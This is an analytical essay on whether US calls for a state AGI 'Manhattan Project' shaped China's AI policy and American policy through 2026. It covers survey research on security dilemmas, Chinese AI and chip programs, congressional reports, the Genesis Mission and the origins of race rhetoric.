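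The same applies to the United States. In the original example, building would be safer only if it cut the 20 percent danger from China to about 11 percent or less. That again raises Gwern's question of how the winner would keep China from building its own system soon afterwards.

### How Americans and Chinese judge each other's motives

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) offers some experimental evidence about how people form these beliefs. Parallel survey experiments on the American and Chinese publics, conducted in 2016, used two conflict scenarios, one set in the South China Sea and the other in Hawaii. According to Abbe, people in each country thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese intentions.

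The researchers also asked some people to first consider the other side's perspective. Americans who did so were more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but Chinese respondents became less willing. They tended to see American de-escalation as weakness, and more of them wanted to escalate in response. This weakens the hope that Beijing would treat American restraint as a friendly gesture, though the critics who advise silence mostly want Beijing not to think about AGI at all.

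In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) looked for ways to reduce the suspicion. In early 2020 and mid-2023, they asked people in both countries to consider things that should calm a security dilemma, including trade ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, and the fact that the other side feels threatened too. None of these appeared to reduce people's fears easily.

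American opinion of China has also hardened since 2016. Abbe reports that the share of Americans who regard China as an enemy peaked at 42 percent in 2024, and suggests that Americans may now react more like the Chinese respondents did.

Yoder and Haynes (2021), in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, had people play a laboratory game based on a standard model of the problem. Signals moved players in the direction the model predicted, but players cooperated much less often than it predicted. Whether they could reassure each other depended heavily on how much they trusted each other at the start.

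None of these studies tested how anyone reacts to an advisory report on AI, and the surveys covered ordinary citizens, who don't decide whether China builds AGI. In a 2022 analysis of 162 pairs of experimental treatments, Kertzer found that political scientists tend to overstate how differently leaders and the public make decisions. That is some reason to take the surveys seriously, but it is much weaker evidence than a study of the Chinese leadership would be.

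Leaders also decide in groups. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) found that groups start with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals do, and change it less in response to new information. If China's top leaders behave this way, their first impression of American intentions will count for more than anything the commission later recommends.

Public opinion could affect Chinese leaders too. In a 2015 survey experiment in China, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston tested five ways for a leader to make concessions in a territorial crisis. Four raised approval of the leader, but backing down under American military threats lowered it, especially among nationalists. A loud American campaign for dominance might similarly make it harder for Chinese leaders to hold back openly. However, an advisory report is much milder than a military threat, and Chinese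 leaders could spend less on AGI without announcing it.

### Which beliefs would have to be close to the line

The surveys suggest that many Chinese people distrusted American intentions well before the commission made its proposal. If China's leaders shared that distrust and accepted the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's table, they should have been racing already, because they could see that American companies were trying to build AGI and had little reason to expect Washington to stop them. Yet the best evidence is that China had not begun an all-out effort by November 2024.

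The most likely explanation for Beijing's choice to be a fast follower is that China's leaders did not think superintelligence was close, or did not think that being first would be decisive. A fast follower can wait whether or not its rival races, so news about American intentions would not change that choice. China's leaders would first have to change their minds about how close superintelligence is or how much being first matters.

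An official American call might do a little to change Beijing's choice, because it shows that some people in Washington take AGI seriously enough to ask for public money. But the commission has no special authority on AI, and China has plenty of researchers who can judge the technology for themselves.

A call would be most likely to change Beijing's decision if Chinese leaders believed in superintelligence but still thought the United States might hold back. They would also have to believe that their own program could reduce the danger, and that the commission was a reasonable guide to what Washington would do. The period when a call could have this effect could be short because the two countries trust each other so little. Leaders who came to believe that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the other might decide to race almost at once, before an American commission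 recommended it.

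## What China has said and done about AGI

China's plans, budgets and public statements give some idea of how close its leaders have come to racing for AGI. Whether American calls influenced them is a separate question, because the Chinese state could be pursuing AGI for its own reasons, and American advocacy could affect Chinese policy without leading the state to pursue AGI.

If China were running a program like the one the commission proposed, its leaders would have made AGI the goal, whatever they called it, and concentrated money and computing power on it. By 2026 China had a roughly similar program, but its goal was to make chips.

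### Plans for AI

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017. Axios (2017) reported that the plan called for China to catch up with American AI research by 2020 and become the world's "premier artificial intelligence innovation center" by 2030.

Gregory Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019) draws on four trips to China in the second half of 2018, when he met senior diplomats, heads of military AI research and company executives. It concludes that China's leaders, including Xi Jinping, thought being at the forefront of AI was critical to military and economic power. In October 2018, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI and said China must hold "the high ground" in core AI technologies.

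Also in 2018, a report from Tsinghua University in Beijing described AI as a race of "two giants", China and the United States. This counts against Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim that the race story is almost entirely an American product. But the Tsinghua researchers were comparing research papers, patents, investment and numbers of companies, not describing a race to superintelligence.

The government has never disclosed what it spent on the 2017 plan. Allen thought the total was clearly in the tens of billions of dollars, since at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan, or about $14.7 billion. Regional governments carried out most of the plan, and under it officials were to "follow the rules of the market". Beijing named five companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, as its AI champions. Executives at one of them, SenseTime, told Allen that the title was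 partly meant as reassurance that state-owned firms would not compete with the company. Spreading money across provinces and private companies is ordinary industrial policy, nearly the opposite of how General Groves ran the Manhattan Project.

Later plans have kept to this pattern, according to Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who testified to the House committee on China in April 2026. Chan (2026) said flatly in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers' goal was not AGI. The AI Plus initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025, aims to put AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories, schools and government offices. The latest five-year plan prioritizes "embodied AI", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Robots are also a key target for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund.

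By contrast, the Jamestown Foundation's analyst took the August 2025 plan as a sign that AGI had become central to Beijing's strategy. This reading has some merit, because a government that pays for AI research and spreads AI through its economy is also getting closer to AGI. But officials who thought everything depended on reaching AGI first would be unlikely to put so much effort into bringing AI to hospitals and schools. The Wire China found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. They saw current methods as a promising step toward it but probably not enough, and top leaders had not yet made it a national priority or target.

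### Money and chips

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. Chan told the committee that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. If Beijing were determined to reach AGI first, it would probably close some of this gap with public money. The $138 billion fund is large enough to help, but only part of it will go to AI.

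The obstacle for China is chips, not electricity, since it added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 alone. Beijing's effort on chips is much closer to what the commission wanted from Washington. Chan described a "Manhattan Project-like program" to make nearly the whole chip supply chain Chinese. Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories and equipment makers. The state supports the equipment makers and, in its five-year plan, calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American controls.

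The program has had mixed results. Chinese firms supplied nearly 41 percent of China's AI chips in 2025, while Nvidia had 90 percent or more of that market before 2023. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, but it is probably years from practical use. For now, factories have to print their finest circuits in several passes with older machines, which ruins many chips and makes the rest expensive.

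China would probably struggle to hide a crash program for AGI. It has good reasons to conceal how its chip industry is doing, yet outsiders have learned a lot about it from market research and the press. A crash program would need a very large share of the country's best chips, and somebody would probably notice that they were missing from the market. A small research effort like the one in Wuhan would be much easier to miss.

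In 2025 China declined to buy Nvidia's H20 chips after the Trump administration had made them available. In *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution interview with Brian Tse of the Beijing organization Concordia AI, the host asked why a country in an all-out race would not buy every chip it could get. China's refusal is good evidence against a sprint, because a government that expected the contest to be over in two or three years would be unlikely to turn down chips it could use now. It is weaker evidence against a longer effort, since turning Nvidia away gives Huawei more customers and makes China less dependent on Washington.

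### What companies and the military want

Some Chinese executives talk about AGI. Chan named DeepSeek and Alibaba as companies that say they are trying to achieve it, but thought the industry as a whole had other priorities. Tse similarly portrays Chinese developers as less concerned than Americans with when AGI will arrive, or with an intelligence explosion, and more concerned with practical uses. Concordia AI works with Chinese labs and helps set national standards, so Tse knows these people well, though he may also be inclined to describe them favorably. He added that technology and policy circles are more closely connected in China than in the United States. If so, a founder who became convinced that AGI was near could tell officials without much trouble.

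Chinese researchers are not confident of winning a race to AGI. According to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, scientists from Alibaba, Tencent and leading start-ups at Tsinghua's AGI-Next summit put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years at less than 20 percent. One speaker thought even that might be "highly optimistic". Scientists who want more chips have a reason to stress how far behind they are. Still, a government that heard these odds and believed that coming second meant subjugation should be alarmed, and China's policies do not suggest that its government is.

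China's military has been interested in AI since at least 2016. In March of that year AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Within months, the joint command center of China's Central Military Commission published an argument that the victory showed AI's enormous potential for command and decision-making. In early 2018 the defense ministry set up two research centers for AI and unmanned systems, which soon had more than 200 researchers between them, compared with about 700 staff at DeepMind at the time.

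Allen found that Chinese officers and defense executives saw AI as a chance to leapfrog the United States. They thought, for example, that cheap unmanned submarines could threaten American aircraft carriers, so China wouldn't have to build an equal fleet. None of this requires AGI, but Aschenbrenner's essay is also based on the idea that a new technology could make an enemy's best weapons obsolete. That idea would probably appeal more to the Chinese military than to the ministries that run AI Plus.

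Chinese officials have also warned against an AI arms race. In a 2018 speech, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation to prevent the threat from AI, and a government think tank urged Beijing that year to avoid arms races. Allen pointed out that China was also developing and exporting increasingly autonomous weapons. He did not think this proved the officials insincere, since governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them.

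### Brookings and the House committees

In his March 2026 Brookings commentary on China's AI races, Chan named three: making models more efficient, getting people to adopt them, and building them into physical machines. His evidence is mostly public, including test scores, spending plans, sales figures, policy documents and press reports. It is good evidence of what companies are building, but it can't show what Xi says in private or how much of the pattern is by choice. Chinese start-ups work on efficiency largely because they can't get enough chips, so their goals might change if they could.

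In two investigations published in November 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that Beijing "wants control of the full AI stack, not just competitive applications", the news agency ANI reported in *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling* (2026). The committee said China was legally buying chips and chipmaking machines, smuggling chips it could not buy legally, and using large-scale fraud to extract the abilities of American models.

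The same committee and the House Committee on Homeland Security then published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Over seven months, the committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and received classified briefings. The report is therefore a strong source on why American companies use Chinese models, but a weaker one on what Beijing wants. In the foreword, the chairmen cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence" and writing by researchers at a state academy about making foreign users dependent on Chinese technology. The classified annex may contain more.

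Chan and the committees agree more than their tone suggests. Chan had told the select committee in April that China was taking a "full-stack approach", from chips to applications. He also called the copying of American models serious, but said it could not account for all of China's progress because Chinese labs had published real innovations of their own. The chairmen did not accuse Beijing of a crash program for AGI. They in effect described China as a fast follower, writing that America was "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'" while Beijing used "stolen intelligence to close the gap".

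China can be a serious rival even as a fast follower. According to the joint report, an American developer found in September 2026 that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The chairmen concluded that Americans can no longer assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Five months is only slightly less than six, but it fits Graylin's estimate that one Chinese model was a few months behind the best American ones. If China controlled the whole supply chain, it could also start a bid for AGI later, when Washington could no longer withhold chips.

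On the public evidence, several Chinese companies were trying to build AGI at the end of 2026, but the Chinese state was not making an all-out bid for it. This conclusion is somewhat less certain than it was for November 2024, because China now has better models, more chips of its own and more reason to keep its plans quiet.

### American influence on the 2017 plan

In one earlier case, American statements appear to have shaped Chinese AI policy. The Obama administration released a national research strategy for AI in October 2016, one of three AI reports it issued late that year (Kania 2017, *Battlefield Singularity*, preface). The State Council's plan followed nine months later.

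Foreign Policy's *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017) found the Chinese plan strikingly similar to the White House reports. Both called for more long-term research funding, cooperation between government and technology companies, more training of AI specialists, and steps to limit the harm to workers. Many specific policies were also similar, and the article suggested that a reader might understandably think the Chinese plan was written with the American reports at hand.

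A public American proposal for an AGI project would almost certainly have reached Chinese analysts. Allen found that Chinese government bodies routinely translated, circulated and analyzed American government and think tank reports on AI. One Chinese government white paper from September 2018 had a section summarizing a study that Allen had co-written.

The argument that the American reports influenced the Chinese plan still rests mainly on the similarities between them. Almost any government that wanted to lead in AI would promise money for research and training, so some of the overlap would exist without any influence. AlphaGo is a competing explanation, since it came before both the reports and the plan, and beating the world's best players at an ancient Chinese game was more memorable than a white paper. Axios, following The New York Times, wrote that defeat at Go had given China a "Sputnik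 moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans into a space program in 1957.

If the White House reports did matter, Chinese officials seem to have treated them as good advice. They had little reason to copy the US strategy out of fear, which is the reaction that critics of an AGI project worry about, because they could see that Washington was neglecting it. By the time China issued its plan, the Trump administration was proposing to cut AI research at the National Science Foundation by 10 percent, to $175 million, and more than 70 of the 100 posts in the White House science office were unfilled.

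The Chinese government could also treat the commission's recommendation as advice. A Chinese scientist seeking money for AGI research could show the report to a ministry as proof that serious people in Washington thought AGI was worth a national program. This would work even if nobody in Beijing expected Congress to act, so the commission's lack of power would do little to prevent it.

Chinese planners had apparently borrowed from an American strategy, and Americans soon used the resulting plan to argue for a bigger American effort. In December 2017, *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI*, an article on the website of the Center for a New American Security, described the Chinese plan and argued that the United States "must match it".

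### Reactions to the commission's recommendation

China's foreign ministry does not seem to have reacted to the 2024 recommendation when it appeared. The commission published its report on November 19, but the report does not come up in the ministry's press conference transcripts for November 20 (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 20, 2024*) or November 22.

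Spokespeople mainly answer questions, so part of the explanation is that no journalist asked. But on both days, reporters from Chinese state media asked questions that let Lin promote Chinese policies. If the ministry had wanted to denounce an American plan for AI dominance, one of them could easily have asked about the plan.

The ministry sometimes responds to American proposals before they become policy. When asked on November 11 about a bill that some House Republicans were drafting to end China's normal trade status, Lin accused them of trying to drag the two countries back to the Cold War (Global Times, *Chinese FM slams certain US politicians*, 2024). In December he criticized the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military as biased (Xin, *FM slams Pentagon report, says 'it lays little emphasis on truth'*, 2024). The ministry had opportunities to criticize the AGI proposal too.

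Chinese state media did notice the AGI proposal. *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024), a China Daily article of November 28, mentioned the "Manhattan Project-like" program near the top, next to the proposal on trade status. The only Chinese scholar it quoted, Yang Nan of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, talked entirely about trade. On the AGI proposal, it quoted Anthony Moretti, a communications professor in Pennsylvania, who said Washington had come to see nearly all Chinese technology as a threat, and then moved on to data collection. The article portrayed the United States as weak and defensive.

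Chinese officials' public silence about the commission's recommendation could mean that they skimmed it and forgot it, or that they were alarmed enough to start a secret program. The first seems likelier, because even later Chinese coverage of the commission gave the recommendation little attention.

### A timeline, 2016 to 2026

The table lists American statements next to Chinese decisions. A separate column covers other events that could have influenced Beijing, including American actions.

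| Date | American statements | Other events | Chinese decisions and reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | White House reports on AI | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Military command center publishes on AI in command |
| 2017 | Calls to match China's plan | Proposed cuts to US research funding | National AI plan |
| 2018 | | US ban on sales to the telecom firm ZTE | Military AI research centers; Politburo session on AI |
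| 2022–23 | | US chip controls; release of ChatGPT | Faster drive for chip self-sufficiency |
| June–Nov. 2024 | Aschenbrenner's essay; the commission's recommendation | | No known official response |
| Jan.–March 2025 | Stargate announcement; commissioners repeat the call to Axios; *Superintelligence Strategy* | DeepSeek's R1 model | 1 trillion yuan for AI infrastructure |
| July–Dec. 2025 | AI Action Plan; Genesis Mission | H20 chips available to China | AI Plus; refusal of the H20; AI system for science |
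| 2026 | House committee reports | Models able to build cyberattack tools | Five-year plan's "extraordinary measures" on chips |

Most of China's ambitions in AI predate the calls for an AGI Manhattan Project, so the calls can't have caused them. The 2017 plan, the military research centers and the start of the chip drive all came before Aschenbrenner and the commission wrote in 2024.

The order of events proves much less about decisions made after November 2024. AI Plus came nine months after the commission's recommendation and a month after the White House announced that it was seeking global dominance in AI. Large government programs usually take longer than a month to draft, so the White House plan can't have influenced AI Plus much, but nine months was long enough for the commission's recommendation to have had some influence.

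The content of a decision is often a better clue to what prompted it than its date. China's 2017 plan resembled the American reports in detail. AI Plus, which aims to get AI into schools and hospitals, looks nothing like the commission's proposal to race to a single goal through large contracts with leading companies, so it is unlikely to have been a response to that proposal. China's chip program most resembles an American-style crash program, and its causes are better documented.

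The timeline also omits anything China decided in secret. And if a call had persuaded Chinese leaders in late 2024, their program might still be in its planning stage two years later.

### Other causes

China had its own reasons to invest in AI. In *Shooting the Suns*, Nicholas Bequelin (2026) traces its approach to Deng Xiaoping, who came to power in 1978 and decided to make science and technology the engine of development. By 1984 the Chinese Academy of Sciences had a small laboratory for pattern recognition, the field from which much of modern AI grew. Bequelin thinks talk of a race obscures this history, but also that American pressure strongly affects how China now deals with AI.

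Export controls are the clearest case of that pressure. In November 2018 Tan Tieniu, a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, spoke to the standing committee of China's legislature about the American ban on sales to ZTE, which had brought the company close to bankruptcy. He said the ban showed the importance of technology that China could control, and that the country should "learn its lesson". Chan says later controls on Huawei, chipmaking machines and AI chips "sent shockwaves" through the Chinese system and led policymakers to put self-sufficiency first.

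American chip controls sped up a Chinese effort that already existed. In 2014, China announced a goal of leading the world in chips by 2030 and set up a chip fund of about $150 billion, a third of which was available by 2017. The controls made the effort broader and more urgent. They also led Chinese companies to buy chips they would not otherwise have bought. *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a Brookings podcast from June 2026, concluded that Chinese policymakers still had an incentive to push harder for a self-reliant supply chain.

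This is the closest recorded example of what critics of an AGI project fear. The United States acted to keep its lead, and China responded with a concentrated state program that may weaken that lead in the long run. But China was responding to an action that cost its companies a great deal. Tan, a Chinese official, also said in the speech what China should do and which American decision was the reason. Nobody has produced a similar speech about the commission's recommendation or Aschenbrenner's essay.

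ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the first broad controls on AI chips, so it is hard to separate their effects on what China did in 2023. It is more informative that most of China's influential policy advisers remained unconvinced that AGI was close even after ChatGPT succeeded. A paragraph in a report to Congress was unlikely to persuade them if a working product had not.

DeepSeek's success in January 2025 came two months after the commission's recommendation and in the same month as the Stargate announcement. All three could lead China to spend more on AI, the recommendation and Stargate because they might frighten Beijing, and DeepSeek because it gave Beijing grounds for confidence. China's behavior since then looks more like confidence. A frightened government would probably pull its best researchers into a closed program, as the United States did in 1942. Chinese labs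 instead kept publishing their methods and giving their models away, and the State Council encouraged them to do so.

That openness may not last. The joint House report says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Rendall and colleagues took the absence of secrecy and technology controls as a sign that AI was not yet a race like the nuclear one, so new restrictions would be a reason to reconsider that view. But they would not show that American advocacy was to blame. By autumn 2026, Chinese officials could see that a publicly downloadable Chinese model could build hacking tools, and that alone would be a reason to restrict the next one.

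## Whether the calls changed American policy

Calls for a state AGI project could have intensified the race even if nobody in Beijing took them seriously. If they persuaded Washington to build the project, or to drop its restraints on AI, China would have had an actual change in American policy to respond to.

By the end of 2026 the US government had no publicly known crash program to build AGI. It did have a large AI program for science and new power over when companies could release their models, and the president often talked about winning the AI race.

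### What became of the recommendation

Congress does not appear to have passed a law creating or funding the program. Commissions' recommendations often go unenacted, but Congress has adopted some of this commission's before. The *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) says that the commission made several proposals on screening foreign investment in 2017, and that Congress put many of them into a law the following year. The commission returned to the subject in 2023 and 2025.

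The commission's 2025 list has 28 recommendations, and none of the 27 public ones repeats the call for an AGI project. Those that concern AI are narrower. The commission wanted advanced chips to carry tracking technology, and Chinese customers to rent the most powerful ones through the cloud instead of buying them. It also asked for a task force on robots and drones under the national security adviser, and for a government-owned, contractor-run factory that could produce unmanned weapons quickly.

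The commission's racing language had moved to quantum computing. It asked Congress to set and heavily fund a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. It presumed that China was racing to build a quantum computer able to break codes and was probably hiding its most advanced work. Michael Kuiken had urged his colleagues to take the same approach to AGI, assuming the worst about China without waiting for proof. The commission also warned that "first-mover advantage could yield irreversible strategic consequences." AI appears in the quantum recommendation mostly in parentheses, in a sentence about what will happen to "whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)." The press followed the commission's emphasis, and Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with the quantum plan.

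The commission's Recommendation 8 is classified. The public list gives only its subject, advanced technology competition with China, so it could be a renewed call for an AGI project. If it is, critics should object to it less than to a public call, because Beijing can't be alarmed by a proposal it hasn't read.

In 2026 the commission's published work moved further from the idea of a sprint. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from its research working group, still describes a contest over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades, but it attributes China's strength to cheap open models and their use in factories, logistics networks and robotics, which reinforce each other. A commission press release for a glossary of AI terms said the two countries were pursuing "fundamentally different theories of how AI leadership is won." That is close to what Kyle Chan told Congress, and hard to reconcile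 with Jacob Helberg's 2024 statement that China was racing toward AGI. In August Kuiken presented a report on how China collects and trades data. Guancha quoted him as saying that a national data strategy was "our most important recommendation." Less than two years earlier, the commission's top recommendation had concerned AGI.

The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress*, published on November 18, has a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights." According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the report makes 30 recommendations. Its AI proposals include independent security reviews before anyone uses Chinese open-weight models in critical infrastructure or other sensitive settings. They would also require companies selling advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales didn't take manufacturing capacity American buyers needed. Radio Free Asia did not list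 all 30 recommendations, but its summary doesn't mention a second call for an AGI Manhattan Project, which would have been news.

The commission does not seem to have explained why it dropped the proposal. Its members may have decided that private companies were already spending more than Congress ever would, or they may have changed their minds about China. Either way, anyone in Beijing who took the 2024 recommendation as a sign of future American policy had some reason to revise that view a year later.

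Other parts of Congress wanted yet another approach. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China issued a joint report, which found that the United States had no open-weight model to match the Chinese ones on price and performance. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative." A cheap model that anybody can download is nearly the opposite of a secret weapon, and the chairmen drew their comparison with Huawei's telephone equipment rather than the atomic bomb.

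### The Genesis Mission

The nearest thing to an official AI Manhattan Project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025. The White House compared it to the original, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright had been using the comparison since that February, when he spoke of "Manhattan Project 2."

The mission, led by the Energy Department, aims to use AI to speed up scientific research. The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says it brings together 15 federal agencies, along with companies, universities and the department's national laboratories. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to 278 research projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) in The Next Web.

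That averages about $18 million a project. General Groves also paid for several approaches at once, but all of them were ways to build an atomic bomb. The Genesis money is spread over hundreds of separate questions, and a success in one would not make the others unnecessary. The total is also less than 1 percent of the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026. A government that wanted to reach AGI ahead of those companies, or to buy their help on the scale the commission had in mind, would need to spend far more.

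The mission could still contribute to AGI indirectly, because laboratories that learn to automate research in chemistry or physics may learn things that help automate AI research. Some of these laboratories also design nuclear weapons, so Chinese planners have reason to watch the mission closely. But the government's announced aim is better science, and its spending fits that aim.

The commission's 2024 recommendation probably didn't inspire the mission either. The mission came a year later and has little in common with the recommendation except the comparison to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department, which inherited its oldest laboratories from that project, could easily have made the comparison itself.

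### "Super Intelligence" as an official term

In the autumn of 2026, the administration's language became much more like Leopold Aschenbrenner's. On September 29, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The government now declares on its AI website that America is in a race for Super Intelligence and intends to win it.

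In context, this is a change of label, though taken literally it would be the most provocative thing an American government has said on the subject. The same website uses "Super Intelligence" for faster data center permits, technology exports and a competition for schoolchildren. According to the site, the winner will be whoever builds "the largest SI ecosystem," which is a claim about market share. A Chinese analyst will see that from the whole page but might not from a translated headline alone. If Washington ever does start a project to build superintelligence in the strict sense, the new vocabulary will make that harder to recognize from official documents.

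Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force," which he wrote would coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep America in the lead (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes it as a team of four. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) names three of the members: Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

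So far the group only coordinates, and the announcement gives it no laboratories, contracts or system to build, though a committee like this could one day oversee a state project. The choice of an intelligence chief to lead it does suggest that the White House increasingly sees AI as a security matter, as Aschenbrenner predicted and critics of race talk feared.

### Control over model releases

The US government sharply tightened its control over AI companies in 2026. In June, an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order said it created no licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.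 An October article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, described the result as a licensing system in practice.

The government had a great deal of power, but it used that power to inspect products and hold them back, not to speed up development. The best-known federal intervention in 2026 took two models off the market for nearly three weeks. A project's supporters might see this power as half of what they wanted, but the companies still chose what to build that year, paid for it and owned it.

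The controls do fit Aschenbrenner's forecast that officials would take charge as AI became more alarming. A government that already sees each new model before the public does would find it easier to start a state project. But if a state project comes about that way, the cause will have been the models' capabilities rather than the calls for one.

The same facts may look less reassuring to Beijing. Chinese officials who suspected that American AI companies answered to the security agencies can now point to a framework that gives the government early access to the companies' best models. They could reasonably conclude that an American lead in commercial AI is also a lead for the American state, even without a Manhattan Project.

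### Who spread the race story

The commission's proposal was not adopted, but it came out of much wider talk of a race with China, and that talk may have influenced Washington. The most detailed research on the origins of that talk is *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim released in April 2026, as Rendall and colleagues note. Its subtitle calls technology companies and their allies "power brokers" in the AI race. An investigation by Transformer, which Hashim edits, draws on the same research, so the paper and the investigation should count as one body of evidence.

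They describe two phases, the first under President Biden, when the people who shaped policy tended to believe in AGI. In 2021 a national commission on AI chaired by Eric Schmidt called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Several people from the same small circle of think tanks and foundations then took jobs in the White House and worked on the October 2022 chip controls. After ChatGPT appeared, senior officials grew more worried that AGI might come soon and give whoever built it a lasting advantage.

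The Trump administration still described AI as a race with China but changed its view of how to win. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong." David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology. On that view, selling chips to China made sense, though people who expected AGI to decide the balance of power considered it close to madness.

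Many of those who described AI as a race with China stood to gain from that view. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI attended Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and the next day ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War." His company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive made similar arguments, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that reportedly grew to more than $1.5 billion.

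The research documents well who said what, who got contracts and who got jobs. It is weaker evidence of influence, because an official who heard a sales pitch and then signed a contract may have wanted the product anyway. Transformer also acknowledges that its own position is awkward, because its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the foundations Transformer lists as having shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

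Some people who described AI as a race with China did not support a state project. Within two months of placing his advertisement, Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Schmidt and Dan Hendrycks, and it opposed a government crash program. Most companies had no reason to want one, since the project Aschenbrenner described would put the government in charge of them. They asked instead for contracts, cheap power and freedom from rules.

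### Race talk as an argument against regulation

If companies used the race story mainly to avoid rules, its largest effect on policy may have been to remove restraints. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri finds this belief in the language of both governments and companies. Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. OpenAI warned Washington that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." The publication Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan, with at least one attached to every proposal.

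Abiri's article does not dispute that there is a race, but argues that deregulation would be a bad way to win it. The article argues that the strategy works only if a lead gained by moving fast lasts, rules slow companies down a lot, and the extra speed makes the country safer on balance. On the first condition, it reports that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. On the second, it argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. On the third, it says that deregulated AI would help enemies with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and make it more likely that someone releases a system nobody can control.

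The point about short-lived leads is the strongest, and it is also a problem for the commission, which assumed that getting to AGI first would be worth a wartime effort. The argument about investment relies heavily on environmental rules and may not apply to an industry that changes every few months. Past convergence would be a poor guide if there were an intelligence explosion.

Deregulation matters to the US–China race because it could speed up American companies without any state project. China would then face faster competition, and both countries would have less time to make their systems safe. It is harder to say how much race talk contributed to deregulation. Opponents of regulation evidently found such talk useful, but they didn't always get their way. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which supporters said the country needed to avoid losing to China, but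 the ban did not become law. A year later, the administration that had promised to clear away barriers was forcing Anthropic to withdraw models.

### Officials' own reasons

Officials can reply that they worried about China without any prompting from Silicon Valley. By Transformer's own account, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China issued its national AI plan. A defense official who read that plan and then looked at China's military spending could connect the two without Palantir's help. Some of the Biden officials who worked on chip controls had studied the dangers of advanced AI for years before they joined the government. They may have been wrong about AGI, but they did not need to be persuaded to take it seriously.

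Officials could also recognize a claim about China as a sales pitch, as at least one did when Altman claimed in 2017 that China had its own AGI project. And politicians often cite China to justify what they already want to do. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the day he took office, the same day DeepSeek released its R1 model. Sacks later said that R1 showed the president had been right, but R1 could not have been the reason for the decision, since Trump had promised to revoke the order well before.

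The reply is less convincing as a full defense of those who promoted the race story. Advisers can still influence people who already believe something by telling them how urgent it is and what to buy. Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, told Transformer that it was an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to anything would get it done. If so, the race story affected which proposals succeeded, even where it didn't create the fear.

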